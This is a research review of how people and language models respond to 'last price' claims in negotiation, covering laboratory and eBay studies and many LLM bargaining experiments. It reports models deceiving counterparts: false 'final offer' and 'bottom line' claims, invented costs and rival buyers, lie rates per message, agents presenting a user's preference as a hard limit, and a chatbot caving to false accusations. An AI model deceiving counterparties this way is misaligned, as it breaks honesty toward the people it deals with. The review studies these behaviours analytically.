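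Unlike a claim about costs, "this is my last price" contains no information about how much the seller gains, so it shouldn't make an unfair price feel fairer. It could help the seller only if the buyer took it as a sign of high costs or feared losing the deal. Evidence that people yield to cost claims is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a final-offer claim given without a reason.

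People will sometimes refuse an offer even when refusing leaves them worse off, which also makes some of their final-offer claims believable. "I'll refuse anything under 30%" is an empty threat from a program that only maximises its payoff, but a person may carry it out, so a proposer who raises the offer in response may be judging the threat correctly.

### Asking prices and anchors

Sellers' asking prices are another way to test whether people overreact. Onderstal and colleagues had buyers and sellers trade for 25 rounds in a laboratory, with changing partners. Each seller had a private cost of up to 100,000 units of experimental currency, and each buyer had a private value between 50,000 and 150,000. In half of the treatments, the seller first posted a price request. The buyer then made a bid, which the seller could accept or reject regardless of the request.

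Contrary to the cheap-talk prediction, higher requests led to higher bids, and allowing requests helped pairs close deals with little surplus to share. When two buyers competed for the item, requests were less informative and affected bids less.

The requests contained some information about sellers' costs, so buyers had good reason to respond to them a little. An experiment by de Haan and Linde (2022), which Onderstal and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence that people give such numbers too much weight. Numbers chosen at random had a similar effect on offers to numbers chosen by the other bargainer, even though a random number contains no information about the seller.

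Psychologists call this anchoring. It probably explains part of a buyer's response to "55 is my last price", because the sentence contains a number as well as a claim that the number won't change. A buyer who moves from 48 to 51 after reading it might have moved just as far after reading "How about 55?" Earlier work that Onderstal and colleagues review also found that anchoring weakens when people think about the other side's outside option or goals. Telling people to do this might therefore weaken their response to a final-offer claim, although that work tested opening offers.

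### Refusing to move, in the laboratory and on eBay

The reputation experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer concerns bargainers' actions rather than their statements. According to Send and Serena's *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (2022), some participants faced computer players programmed never to give in after making their demand. Participants knew how common these players were and how they behaved, but could not tell whether they were facing one. When the researchers added computers that demanded 20, many more people demanded 20 themselves. This imitation led to costly delays, as Abreu and Gul's theory predicts.

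This result supports the idea that people exploit their opponents' doubt about whether they can move. It gives less support to the idea that listeners defer, because participants knew that some opponents really were immovable, so conceding to a firm demand could be the right decision. The experimenters also supplied the obstinate players, so the result does not show how many would exist in an ordinary market.

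Send and Serena looked for insistent sellers in about 6.7 million American bargaining exchanges on eBay from 2012 and 2013. They call a seller insistent if the seller answers a buyer's first counter-offer by repeating the asking price, for example by asking for $90 again after the buyer offers $70. Only 1.3% of the exchanges included this reply. Sellers who had insisted with earlier buyers were more likely to do it again, so a buyer who knew a seller's history would have some reason to believe the seller's last price.

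When sellers insisted on their price, fewer exchanges ended in agreement, and insistence had no significant relationship with the final price. The data don't show that insistence caused the lost sales, because sellers insisted most often after offers that were either very low or close to the asking price, and a buyer who opens with a very low bid may be unlikely to agree whatever the seller does. The data also don't rule out a small gain in price, because the price comparison requires a completed sale and a reference price for the item, and only about 157,000 exchanges have both. The text of the messages is not included in the data.

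eBay buyers also respond to costless signals of weakness, such as the round asking prices that Backus and colleagues studied. Sellers who used round prices were more likely than others to accept an offer of a given size, as Onderstal and colleagues note in their review. Buyers who bid less on a round-priced item were thus reading the signal correctly.

Written messages also had an effect. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, studied a change on eBay's German site, which had previously allowed only numerical offers. From 23 May 2016, people using the website could add a message of up to 250 characters, while buyers on the mobile app could not. They compared the two groups in a sample of 3.3 million negotiations, from four weeks before the change to four weeks after it.

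About 6% of negotiations by desktop buyers soon included a message. Messages raised the chance of a sale by eight percentage points for the people who used them, which cut the rate of breakdown by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks. Sellers' messages became more alike as they gained experience, and messages resembling those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed. Buyers, most of whom appeared only once in the data, showed no such pattern.

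This seems to contradict Rankin's result that requests led to more refusals, probably because his players had no private information to share, so a message could do little except make a demand. On eBay, a seller can explain a price or describe an item. The German text analysis was consistent with earlier findings that cost-based explanations work and gushing messages can backfire, but Backus and colleagues don't isolate messages that call a price final. The sums were also small compared with those in most negotiations, a limit that NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* acknowledges for eBay data generally.

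### People and models in the same games

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models by giving both the same game, in which players traded coloured chips. Three players each held ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. A player who valued blue at $0.20 could therefore gain by trading blue chips for green with someone who valued blue at $0.90. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in total, and the other two accepted or refused each proposal.

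The researchers recruited 216 people and replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and the better-performing language-model agents achieved 62%. The models proposed cautious trades that gave other players a good deal, and they accepted most of the offers they received. People proposed trades closer to an equal split, but other players refused more of them.

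Models played only against other models, which made generous proposals, so their high acceptance rate doesn't show that they were deferential. A person might have accepted those proposals just as often. Comparing willingness to concede would require showing people and models the same offers. The players proposed and answered trades without claiming that any trade was final.

A high acceptance rate isn't always good. The third type of player in the study was a program that estimated the other players' values from their replies and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. The other players often refused, yet groups with these programs achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain, more than people or language models did. A refusal did little harm when more turns remained, and it helped the program estimate the other players' values.

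*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) tests people against language models in negotiation games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each delay. In another, they haggle over the price of an item. The experimenters can allow free text or restrict the players to structured offers. Depending on the game and the role, people did either better or worse than all 13 models in the study.

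A general claim such as "models concede more than people" is therefore unsafe, even within one set of economic games. The result measures a player's whole performance, including opening offers and decisions about when to stop, not the response to any particular message.

Researchers have also used the human decisions from these games to test whether models can predict what people do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further to give responses that people approve of. The researchers showed each model the conversation up to the point where a person had to decide, and measured how well the probability it gave to accepting correlated with the real decisions.

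The base model's predictions correlated better than the aligned models' in 75 of 79 valid comparisons for the bargaining game and 25 of 26 for price negotiation. Telling the models to act as a selfish or emotional player did not eliminate the difference. But aligned models did better in the first round, before the players had any history with each other, and on games with only one round.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. Such predictions work for simple decisions but miss the retaliation and changing trust that develop over several rounds. Final-offer claims usually come after some haggling, when the aligned models predicted people less well. Researchers who use an aligned chatbot as a stand-in for a human buyer may therefore get a misleading picture of how people respond to "last price". But the count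 of wins doesn't measure how large the errors are, and predicting a person's choice is a different task from bargaining for oneself, so an aligned model could predict human refusals badly and still refuse as often as people do.

It is well established that people's offers and decisions respond to claims that nothing enforces, and the experiment with random numbers suggests that some of this response is unjustified. This deference is most plausible when two strangers bargain alone over facts that one of them can't check. It weakens when buyers compete, and discovering a lie can lead to costly retaliation. But none of these experiments added "this is final" to an otherwise identical offer. We therefore don't know how much people concede to that sentence alone, and there is no firm human figure to compare a model's response with.

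## Prompt experiments: agents told to feign hardship, insult or refuse to move

To test how language models respond to pressure, several experiments have given one negotiator a persona prompt, an instruction to bargain in a certain manner, and checked whether it gets better terms. The prompts called for begging, insults or stubbornness. Most of these experiments are indirect evidence about final-offer claims, because a model can follow the instruction without calling an offer final.

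### Begging and insults in NegotiationArena

Bianchi and colleagues ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in 2024, with GPT-4 playing both sides of three games: a trade of two kinds of resource, the division of $100, and the 40/60 sale. The first player always had ordinary instructions. The second had the same instructions, either alone, with an added order to "fake being desperate" and beg, or with an added order to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

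The clearest results came from the division of $100. The first player started with the money, the two could exchange several offers, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. An ordinary second player almost never got more than half, but one given either persona did much more often. The main result was that a model feigning desperation could raise its payoff by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4.

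The second player had much less to gain in the sale, where it was the buyer. Without a persona, GPT-4 already paid only about 41 on average when it bought from the various models. A buyer who pays 41 gains 19. Raising that gain by 20% would require a price of about 37, which is below the seller's cost.

Insults brought more wins but no more money. The insulting player won 82% of games over the $100 and had an average payoff of about $49, close to that of an ordinary second player. The invented results below show how 80 games could produce these figures.

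| | Ordinary second player | Insulting second player |
|---|---|---|
| Gets more than half | 0 games | 53 games, at $65 each |
| Gets exactly half | 64 games | 0 games |
| Gets less than half | 16 games, at $45 each | 12 games, at $40 each |
| No deal | 0 games | 15 games |
| Win rate in decisive games | 0% | 82% |
| Average over all 80 games | $49.00 | $49.06 |

The insulting player averages about $60 in the games that end in a deal. To do better than the ordinary player overall, it needs a deal in more than about 81% of games. It gets one in 65 of 80, almost exactly that rate, so the insults make little difference to its average. But the first player's average falls from $51 to about $32, because it gives up more in most deals and also loses its share in the 15 games without a deal.

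### What else a persona prompt changes

One of the insulting player's messages comes close to a final-offer claim. After the first player offered an even split, the insulting player mocked the offer and demanded at least $70. It later settled for $65, so its stated minimum was false, but it still got $15 more than the first offer.

But the model with the persona also refused the $50 when it made its demand. An ordinary GPT-4 offered half the money called the offer very generous in its private reasoning and saw acceptance as the rational choice. The persona therefore changed the model's decision as well as its wording. A polite refusal with a counter-offer of $70 might have earned the same $65.

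Pleading alone may likewise not explain the begging persona's 20% gain, because a model told to beg may also make lower offers and reject more of the replies. Bianchi and colleagues set the offers themselves in separate two-turn and three-turn games, but those games did not use personas.

Even a prompt that names only an emotion changes how often agents reach a deal. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none, using five models that included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sides were always copies of the same model, and they bargained over 350 consumer products. Buyers with no assigned emotion closed 15.3% of their negotiations, happy buyers 28.9% and angry buyers 0.39%. These rates are low partly because in half of the runs the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no sensible deal existed.

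The main version of the prompt named the emotion and added advice on how to behave, such as "respond firmly" for anger. When Luca and colleagues removed this advice but kept the emotion, deal rates were similar. Angry buyers facing sellers with no assigned emotion agreed in 0.46% of negotiations with the advice and 0.39% without it. A model told only to sound angry also refuses far more deals, so researchers can't assume that a prompt about tone doesn't affect the model's decisions.

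Sellers conceded faster to angry buyers, lowering their price by about 13% of the retail price per round, compared with about 6% for buyers with no emotion. This is weaker evidence of bargaining power than it seems, because the measure divides the total price cut by the number of rounds, and talks with angry buyers were much shorter (6.1 turns on average, compared with 10.6). If sellers make their largest cuts early, a buyer who leaves early will seem to win faster concessions. Angry buyers also rarely benefited from the lower prices, because 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection.

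A final-offer claim such as "This is my last price" suggests that the speaker would rather have no deal than change the price, while an appeal to pity such as "Please, I really need this" suggests that the speaker badly wants a deal. That should lead a listener who cares only about money to offer less, so if begging works, it must work through sympathy, a believable claim of poverty or the offers that accompany it. Evidence that a model yields to begging therefore does not show that it would yield to a final-offer claim.

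### Pleading buyers and pleading sellers

The speaker's role seems to matter a great deal. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, used the same 40/60 sale with a limit of ten turns, but gave personas to both sides and tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran 1,737 negotiations with seven personas, including a control with no assigned personality. Sellers want a high price and buyers a low one, so a persona that helps its side should raise the figures in the first column below and lower those in the second.

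| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 |

Desperate buyers paid about 4 less than control buyers, a fifth of the surplus and almost as good a result as competitive buyers achieved. Desperate sellers gained nothing on average, but they won more often than control sellers (44% against 33%), where a win means a price above 50. The benefit to sellers again appears in the win rate but not in the average price.

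A seller who pleads for a sale may do badly because the plea reveals a weakness, which gives the buyer a reason to hold out. A buyer, by contrast, can plead that the price is too high for its budget, which gives the seller a reason to go lower.

An error in the prompt could also explain the result. In the negotiation that Jeon and colleagues print, the seller's instructions are to beg so that it can spend less, which is the buyer's goal. If other desperate sellers had the same instruction, their results are a poor test of whether pleading can raise a price.

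Competitive and cunning sellers did best, particularly against altruistic or cooperative buyers. These buyers are easier to exploit than an ordinary negotiator, so the averages over all pairings don't show how well the same tactics would work against a model with no persona. The cunning persona also differs from the one in NegotiationArena. Jeon and colleagues describe theirs as using exaggerated or misleading information and don't mention insults, so its higher prices are not evidence that insults work.

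Their scoring somewhat hides the cost of an impasse. They count failed negotiations as draws, along with deals at exactly 50, and list all draws at a price of 50, although a failed sale brings in nothing. But only 5.5% of the negotiations were draws, so this can't explain the largest differences between personas.

The models' private reasoning gives some idea of whether they recognise a plea as a tactic. In the printed negotiation, a desperate seller opened at 80 and begged. The buyer, which had a competitive persona, noted that the plea looked like a tactic, decided to ignore it and offered 40. By the late turns the buyer had raised its offer to 48. With one proposal left, the seller privately planned to ask for 50 while seeming to be at breaking point. It then called 50 its "absolute rock bottom price" and said that going lower would make it default on its loans.

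This is a final-offer claim and a feigned constraint, since the seller's cost was 40. The buyer wrote in private that the seller's emotional state suggested 50 was truly the bottom line, and it accepted. The same model had dismissed a plea at the start but treated a more emotional one as evidence near the end.

Accepting was still a reasonable choice. Suppose a bluffing seller would have accepted a repeated offer of 48, and a refusal would have ended the talks. With a reservation price of 60, the buyer would gain 12 if the seller accepted 48, 10 by paying 50, and nothing if the talks ended. Repeating the offer is worthwhile only if the probability that the seller can't move is below (50 − 48)/(60 − 48), or one in six. A buyer who was 80% sure the seller was bluffing should therefore have paid 50.

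The buyer's reasoning therefore shows that it wrongly believed the seller, but its decision doesn't prove that it deferred. This is also only one example, and Jeon and colleagues don't report how often buyers recognised pleas or believed false limits.

### Final offers that a chatbot made to people

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) shows what a chatbot did when people pushed back against its final offers. The researchers set up ChatGPT 3.5 as a used-car seller at a public event in central Europe and collected 41 negotiations. They told the chatbot and the visitors that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. The chatbot opened at $45,000, with instructions to maximise the price and "negotiate hard", but also to agree on a fair price.

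About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal. Negotiated prices averaged about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. Around a quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about a tenth paid less than $10,000.

Inventing faults was an effective way to lower the price. When one buyer claimed that the paint had rust spots, the chatbot cut its price to $10,000 and called this its final offer. The buyer then asked for a discount over winter tyres, and the chatbot made a new "final offer" of $9,500. When the buyer complained about torn seats, it made a third, of $9,000. In another conversation, the buyer pasted the same sentence about a missing airbag twice, and the price fell from $3,000 to $2,000.

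The chatbot also accepted false accusations of error. In a test by the researchers, a buyer insisted that the seller was supposed to pay the buyer the agreed $37,000, and the chatbot apologised and agreed. Some of the other extreme cases came from someone who tried the game before the event, so they show what was possible more than what ordinary visitors did.

The three successive final offers show that a model can make such a claim and abandon it within a few messages. It is less clear that the chatbot lied, because Schneider and colleagues gave it no reservation price, so it had no hidden limit to misstate. The claim proved false when the chatbot later went lower, but nothing indicates that it had planned to.

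The car was imaginary too, and the chatbot had to make up its brand, age and condition during what the instructions called a game. When a buyer added rust spots, the chatbot had no description to check them against and may have treated them as part of a shared story. A model with a written description of the car and a fixed cost would have had better grounds for refusing.

At other times the chatbot stood firm and lost the sale. It answered a bid of $12,000 with a final offer of $34,000, and the buyer declined and left. In another negotiation it repeated $40,000 as its best and final offer while the buyer stayed near $20,000. Schneider and colleagues report that people commonly gave up after the chatbot had refused at least twice to go lower, and suggest that conceding might have saved some deals. Leaving doesn't show that these buyers disbelieved the claims, because someone who believes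 that $40,000 is final and thinks the car is worth less should also leave.

### Newer models and sellers who refuse to move

Begging seems to have little influence on more recent buyers, while real stubbornness from the seller ends most negotiations. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how to train a buyer, but it also tests a range of existing models against sellers with different personas. The seller was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and each buyer could send up to six messages. The personas included begging, insulting and "unyielding" sellers. The unyielding seller was told to refuse almost every offer and to show that it wouldn't budge until it got the maximum.

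Each buyer's score was its share of the surplus, with zero for no deal and a penalty for offering more than its budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to high, never exceeded its budget, so its average score is roughly its average share of the surplus. Subtracting that share from the deal rate gives an estimate of the seller's average share.

| Seller's persona | Deal rate | GPT-5.4's overall share | Seller's overall share (estimate) |
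|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 40% | 52% |
| Begging | 89.3% | 38% | 51% |
| Insulting | 63.7% | 23% | 41% |
| Unyielding | 6.6% | 3% | 4% |

Begging made almost no difference to how much of the surplus the models captured. GPT-5.4 captured slightly less from the begging seller than from the ordinary one, but the difference is within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, scored slightly higher against the begging seller. Liu and colleagues attribute general-purpose models' low scores against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but the scores are mostly a sign of weak bargaining in general.

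This experiment doesn't show that newer models lack the weakness NegotiationArena found in GPT-4, because the begging player was the buyer in NegotiationArena's sale and is the seller here. Desperate sellers also failed to raise the average price against the older models that Jeon and colleagues tested. To show that newer models resist begging better, an experiment would need to put old and new models in the same role against the same pleas.

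The results for insults are uncertain because Liu and colleagues report GPT-5.4's share of the surplus as 23% in their detailed results, which the table uses, but 13% in their main results. If the lower figure is right, the insulting seller kept about 51%, almost as much as the ordinary seller. The main results also put GPT-5.4's share against the unyielding seller at about zero. That discrepancy matters little, because a seller who closes fewer than 7% of its negotiations can't keep more than 7% of the surplus on average.

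The unyielding persona is the closest of the three to a final-offer claim, but it also makes the seller refuse to move. A buyer who ignored the seller's claims to be firm would still be refused repeatedly. The buyer may also be unable to afford the seller's price. In Liu and colleagues' printed example, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. If an unyielding seller stays at the list price, a buyer who keeps to its budget can't buy, whether or not it believes the seller. The collapse in deals therefore can't show that GPT-5.4 discounted the seller's claims.

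Weaker buyers did give way to the unyielding seller. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 16% of negotiations with the ordinary seller and 52% with the unyielding one. For Qwen3-30B as a buyer, without extra training, the rate rose from 10% to 37%. No belief about the seller's honesty could justify such an offer, since the buyer is better off with no deal. The unyielding seller both claimed to be immovable and kept refusing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claim from that of the refusals.

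## Simulations with hidden price limits: what models claim and what they believe

Models make false final-offer claims even when their instructions don't ask them to be stubborn. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which an agent called $43 its "final ask" while its private reasoning planned a fallback to $41. The claim was false when the agent made it, whether or not the agent ever used the fallback. The chatbot in the used-car game kept replacing its final offers, but there is no such evidence that it planned to.

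An LLM judge found similar claims in PieArena, a set of business-school exercises that Zhu and colleagues used to compare 13 models. In one exercise, a homeowner who can pay up to $17,000 haggles with a contractor who would accept $7,000. OpenAI's o4-mini, as the homeowner, described about $9,500 as "truly my max". Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the contractor, called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line". The two sides could have made a deal at any price between those figures without either learning that the other had bluffed, and the contractor would have received at most a quarter of the $10,000 surplus.

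Bluffs can also be clumsy. Zhu and colleagues tested some models with a private planning step before each message. In one job negotiation, the recruiter privately planned to present a salary of $148,000 as its best package and treat $150,000 as the ceiling for the day. Its next message listed the "best package" but then offered $150,000 if the candidate needed more, which left the candidate no reason to accept $148,000.

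These transcripts prove that models sometimes misstate their limits. They don't show how often.

### How often models misstate their position

Invented alternatives are the easiest false claims to count, but the counts are small. In the house sales that Shah and colleagues ran, 100 with each model, the highest rate was 7%, for o4-mini, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4.1 labelled the strategy in each turn, and the paper doesn't state whether the percentages are shares of negotiations or of labelled strategies. If they are shares of negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative in only seven of its 100, and its difference from people could be due to chance. Invented alternatives were more common in other runs, where the prompt left out the details of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby.

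GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini had the opposite problem when selling. They often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. A seller that has disclosed a floor of $225,000 can no longer persuade the buyer that $230,000 is its limit.

Shah and colleagues also varied the seller's real position. A strong seller had a house in high demand and was in no hurry, while a weak seller needed to sell during a recession. With full details of the house, the median price was the same for strong and weak sellers with three of the four models: $232,500 with GPT-4.1-mini, $235,000 with GPT-4.1-nano and $225,000 with GPT-4o-mini. With o4-mini, the median was higher for the weak seller ($235,000) than for the strong one ($226,300). If a model holds out for the same price whatever its alternatives, a buyer learns little about those alternatives from its firmness.

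The lie rates in PieArena are higher, but they cover more kinds of false claim. Zhu and colleagues count lies per message, so a rate of 0.5 means one lie for every two messages. When the homeowner and contractor bargained over a single price, rates ranged from 0.12 for Grok 3 Mini to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 at 0.29. These figures include false limits and also invented costs, such as the contractor's claim that a tornado had made equipment more expensive to rent.

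Twelve of the 13 models lied more often in this exercise than in exercises with several terms to settle. For o4-mini, the rate of lying rose from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when price is the only term, most arguments rely on costs, urgency or outside quotes that the other side can't check. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate fell from 0.48 to 0.24.

In the single-price exercise, the private planning step cut GPT-5's lie rate from 0.29 to 0.13 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.38 to 0.62. A model's lie rate therefore depends on its set-up, and a small change to the surrounding software can shift it substantially.

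Models that lied more often don't appear to have done better. In the single-price exercise, GPT-5 took 63% of the surplus on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lied most, took 42%, the second-lowest share. Across the 13 models, the correlation between average lie rate and average share of the surplus was about −0.35, but with so few models, this isn't good evidence that lying hurts.

Zhu and colleagues did find a positive relationship between lying and share of the surplus in the exercises with several terms. Across 3,270 deals, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share about 3.2 percentage points higher. This effect is small, though they call the association strong. The gap between the most and least deceptive models in these exercises, about 0.45 lies per message, would correspond to only 1.5 points. The analysis also leaves out failed negotiations,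 so a lie that drove the other side away would not count against the liar.

Pan and colleagues separate the effect of false claims from other reasons for better results. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale and the division of $100 from NegotiationArena. In some runs, the agent's written instructions described its user's preferences. In others, the agent had to ask about them by talking to a language model playing the user, which also had to approve the final deal.

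Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They also engaged in misconduct towards the other side about twice as often, including making false statements about earlier offers and threatening to turn to other buyers when the game had none. But misconduct did not correlate with earnings. When the simulated user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared while the misconduct continued. The gains therefore seem to have come from what the user told the agent rather than from false claims.

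Pan and colleagues also define a tactic called preference hardening, which is very close to a final-offer claim. The agent presents its user's preference as a limit. For example, if a user would like to pay about $50 but could go higher, the agent might tell the seller that its user can't pay more than $50. This false claim is hard to detect without reading the private conversation, because the figure came from the user and the agent hasn't invented a rival bid or a cost.

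A model can also hold its price without calling it final. Zhang and colleagues tracked the offers of 13 models against a scripted counterpart and identified several styles, including opening with an ambitious price and holding it, opening ambitiously and then conceding, and accepting early. Each model kept the same style against different versions of the counterpart.

Holding a price isn't always better than conceding. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.4 seller came down from 55 to 29.72, the buyer's limit. The scripted buyer never accepts a price above its limit, so the seller could not have got a better deal by holding firm. How firmly a model bargains is also a poor guide to whether it will keep to its own limit. GLM-5.1 held strong positions when a deal was possible, but sometimes made offers beyond its reservation price when no sensible deal existed. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly when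 a deal was possible, but kept to its limit when no sensible deal existed.

### When only one side knows both limits

*Used Car Salesbots?* gives the most detailed picture of what models claim and what their counterparts seem to believe. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain with copies of themselves over ten cheap groceries, with 80 negotiations of up to six rounds each in every information condition. For a kilogram of rice, the software drew the seller's lowest acceptable price from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's highest from between $2.10 and $3.00. The seller's minimum never exceeded the buyer's maximum, so a deal was always possible.

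When only the seller had both limits, its prompt also stated that the buyer had only the range of possible floors. This gave the seller a nearly ideal opportunity to make a false final-offer claim, because it had the buyer's exact maximum and its prompt indicated that the buyer could not check the seller's floor. The buyer had the same opportunity when only it had both limits.

The table shows the informed side's honesty, the uninformed side's credulity, and the uninformed side's average share of the surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero. Honesty and credulity are scored from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

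| Model | Seller informed: seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share | Buyer informed: buyer's honesty | Seller's credulity | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% | 1.02 | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% | 1.01 | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% | 1.16 | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% | 1.26 | 2.51 | 67% |
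| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% | 1.23 | 2.69 | 64% |

The informed side's honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. A score of 1 means a party makes misleading claims without technically lying. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a floor of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies about a limit were rare, so most of the low scores came from misleading statements like this one.

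The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, on a scale where 2 means a party weighs claims critically and 3 means it tends to trust them without pushing back.

The uninformed side got the larger share in all ten cases, between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although an informed side that misleads a fairly trusting counterpart ought to do well. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even with every model. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so impasses don't explain the informed side's poor results.

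The two Claude models had the lowest honesty scores when the seller was informed, and their sellers kept about 28% of the surplus, compared with 33% to 42% for the other three models. There was no similar pattern among informed buyers. Five models are too few to show that misleading claims reduced the sellers' gains, but the results also give no evidence that such claims helped the agents that made them.

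The result contradicts game theory less than it first appears to. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite models in which the informed party profits by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer or by delaying strategically. In their game, both sides submit prices at the same time, so neither can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Waiting also carries no penalty before the last round.

Even when everyone knows both limits, the theory doesn't predict a single price for this game. If the buyer bids $2.10 in the last round and the seller asks $2.10, neither can do better by changing its own number, and the same is true of any other price between their limits. A split that favours the uninformed side is surprising, but it doesn't contradict a firm prediction.

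### Why the uninformed side won

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' price table contradicts their discussion of honesty and credulity, where they write that the uninformed party makes the concessions that move the price against it. In the table, the price fell below the even split when only the buyer was uninformed and rose above it when only the seller was, so the informed party gave up more in both cases.

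Their other explanation is that the informed side concedes towards an extreme opening offer from the uninformed side. They add that misleading claims weren't credible enough to change the price, while an opening number isn't a claim, so it isn't scrutinized. This explanation at least fits the direction of the results, and simple arithmetic shows how it could work.

In a sale of rice, the seller's limit might be $1.65 and the buyer's $2.55. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit might open at $1.20, the lowest it could be. A seller who knows the buyer can't pay more than $2.55 has no reason to ask for more. If the seller opens at $2.55 and the two concede at the same rate, they meet at about $1.88, and the seller gets only 25% of the surplus.

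If neither side knows the other's limit, the buyer opens at $1.20, the seller opens at $3.00, and they meet at $2.10, an even split. If both know the limits, they open at $1.65 and $2.55 and still meet at $2.10. The price tilts only when one side knows the other's limit, because the informed side then makes a less extreme opening offer while the other side opens as before. This matches the pattern of the results, although the real shifts were smaller than in the example, where the uninformed side gets 75%. No one in the example has to make or believe a false claim.

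Opening offers also match the final prices in five negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues print. All five lasted at least two rounds.

| Item | Opening bid | Opening ask | Midpoint of opening offers | Midpoint of true limits | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | $1.50 | $3.20 | $2.35 | $1.98 | $2.30 |
| Rice | $2.30 | $2.65 | $2.475 | $2.33 | $2.435 |
| Bananas | $1.20 | $2.10 | $1.65 | $1.60 | $1.55 |
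| Salt | $0.75 | $1.55 | $1.15 | $1.165 | $1.075 |
| Bottled water | $3.50 | $4.75 | $4.125 | $3.955 | $4.10 |

On average, the final price was about 6 cents from the midpoint of the opening offers and about 14 cents from the midpoint of the true limits. The difference is largest for bread, where the seller falsely claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30. A buyer and seller who opened at $1.50 and $3.20 and conceded evenly would have reached almost the same price without that claim. The five examples aren't a representative sample, because four illustrate extreme honesty or credulity scores and the fifth an outright lie.

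In the sale of water, only the buyer knew the other side's price limit. It knew that the seller would accept $3.03, yet it opened at $3.50. It also said that most stores sold the same pack for well under $4, although its instructions said it could buy elsewhere for $4.88. This invented alternative doesn't seem to have worked, as the seller got 58% of the surplus.

The seller in turn rejected $3.50, saying it was too low for its overhead costs. The buyer could see that this was false but didn't challenge it, and raised its bid from $3.80 to $4.10. It had also raised its bid by 30 cents in the previous round, before it read the claim, so the claim had no visible effect on the pace of its concessions.

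Another explanation is that a model is more likely to aim for an even split when it knows both limits. Prices were close to even when both sides knew them. If an informed seller aims for the middle while an uninformed buyer aims for the lowest price it can get, the buyer comes out ahead. Comparing average opening offers across the information conditions would help separate this explanation from anchoring. Every negotiation in the study included messages, so testing whether an opening number succeeds because it escapes scrutiny would require removing the messages and seeing whether prices changed.

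Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot each model's average honesty against its average gain and find almost no difference in gains. This can't show whether honesty helps or hurts a negotiator, because each model bargained with a copy of itself. Any extra share one copy won came from the other, so a model's average gain over both roles was always half its deal rate. Testing whether either approach has an advantage would require an honest model to bargain with a dishonest one.

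### How far to trust the honesty and credulity scores

GPT-5.2 was both the judge in this study and one of the five contestants. Across all the conditions the judge scored, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each averaged about 1.36 for honesty, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.23 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.11. The judge may have favored its own style of bargaining, but Qwen's nearly equal score is some evidence against a simple preference for OpenAI's models. The ranking is uncertain because there was no second judge.

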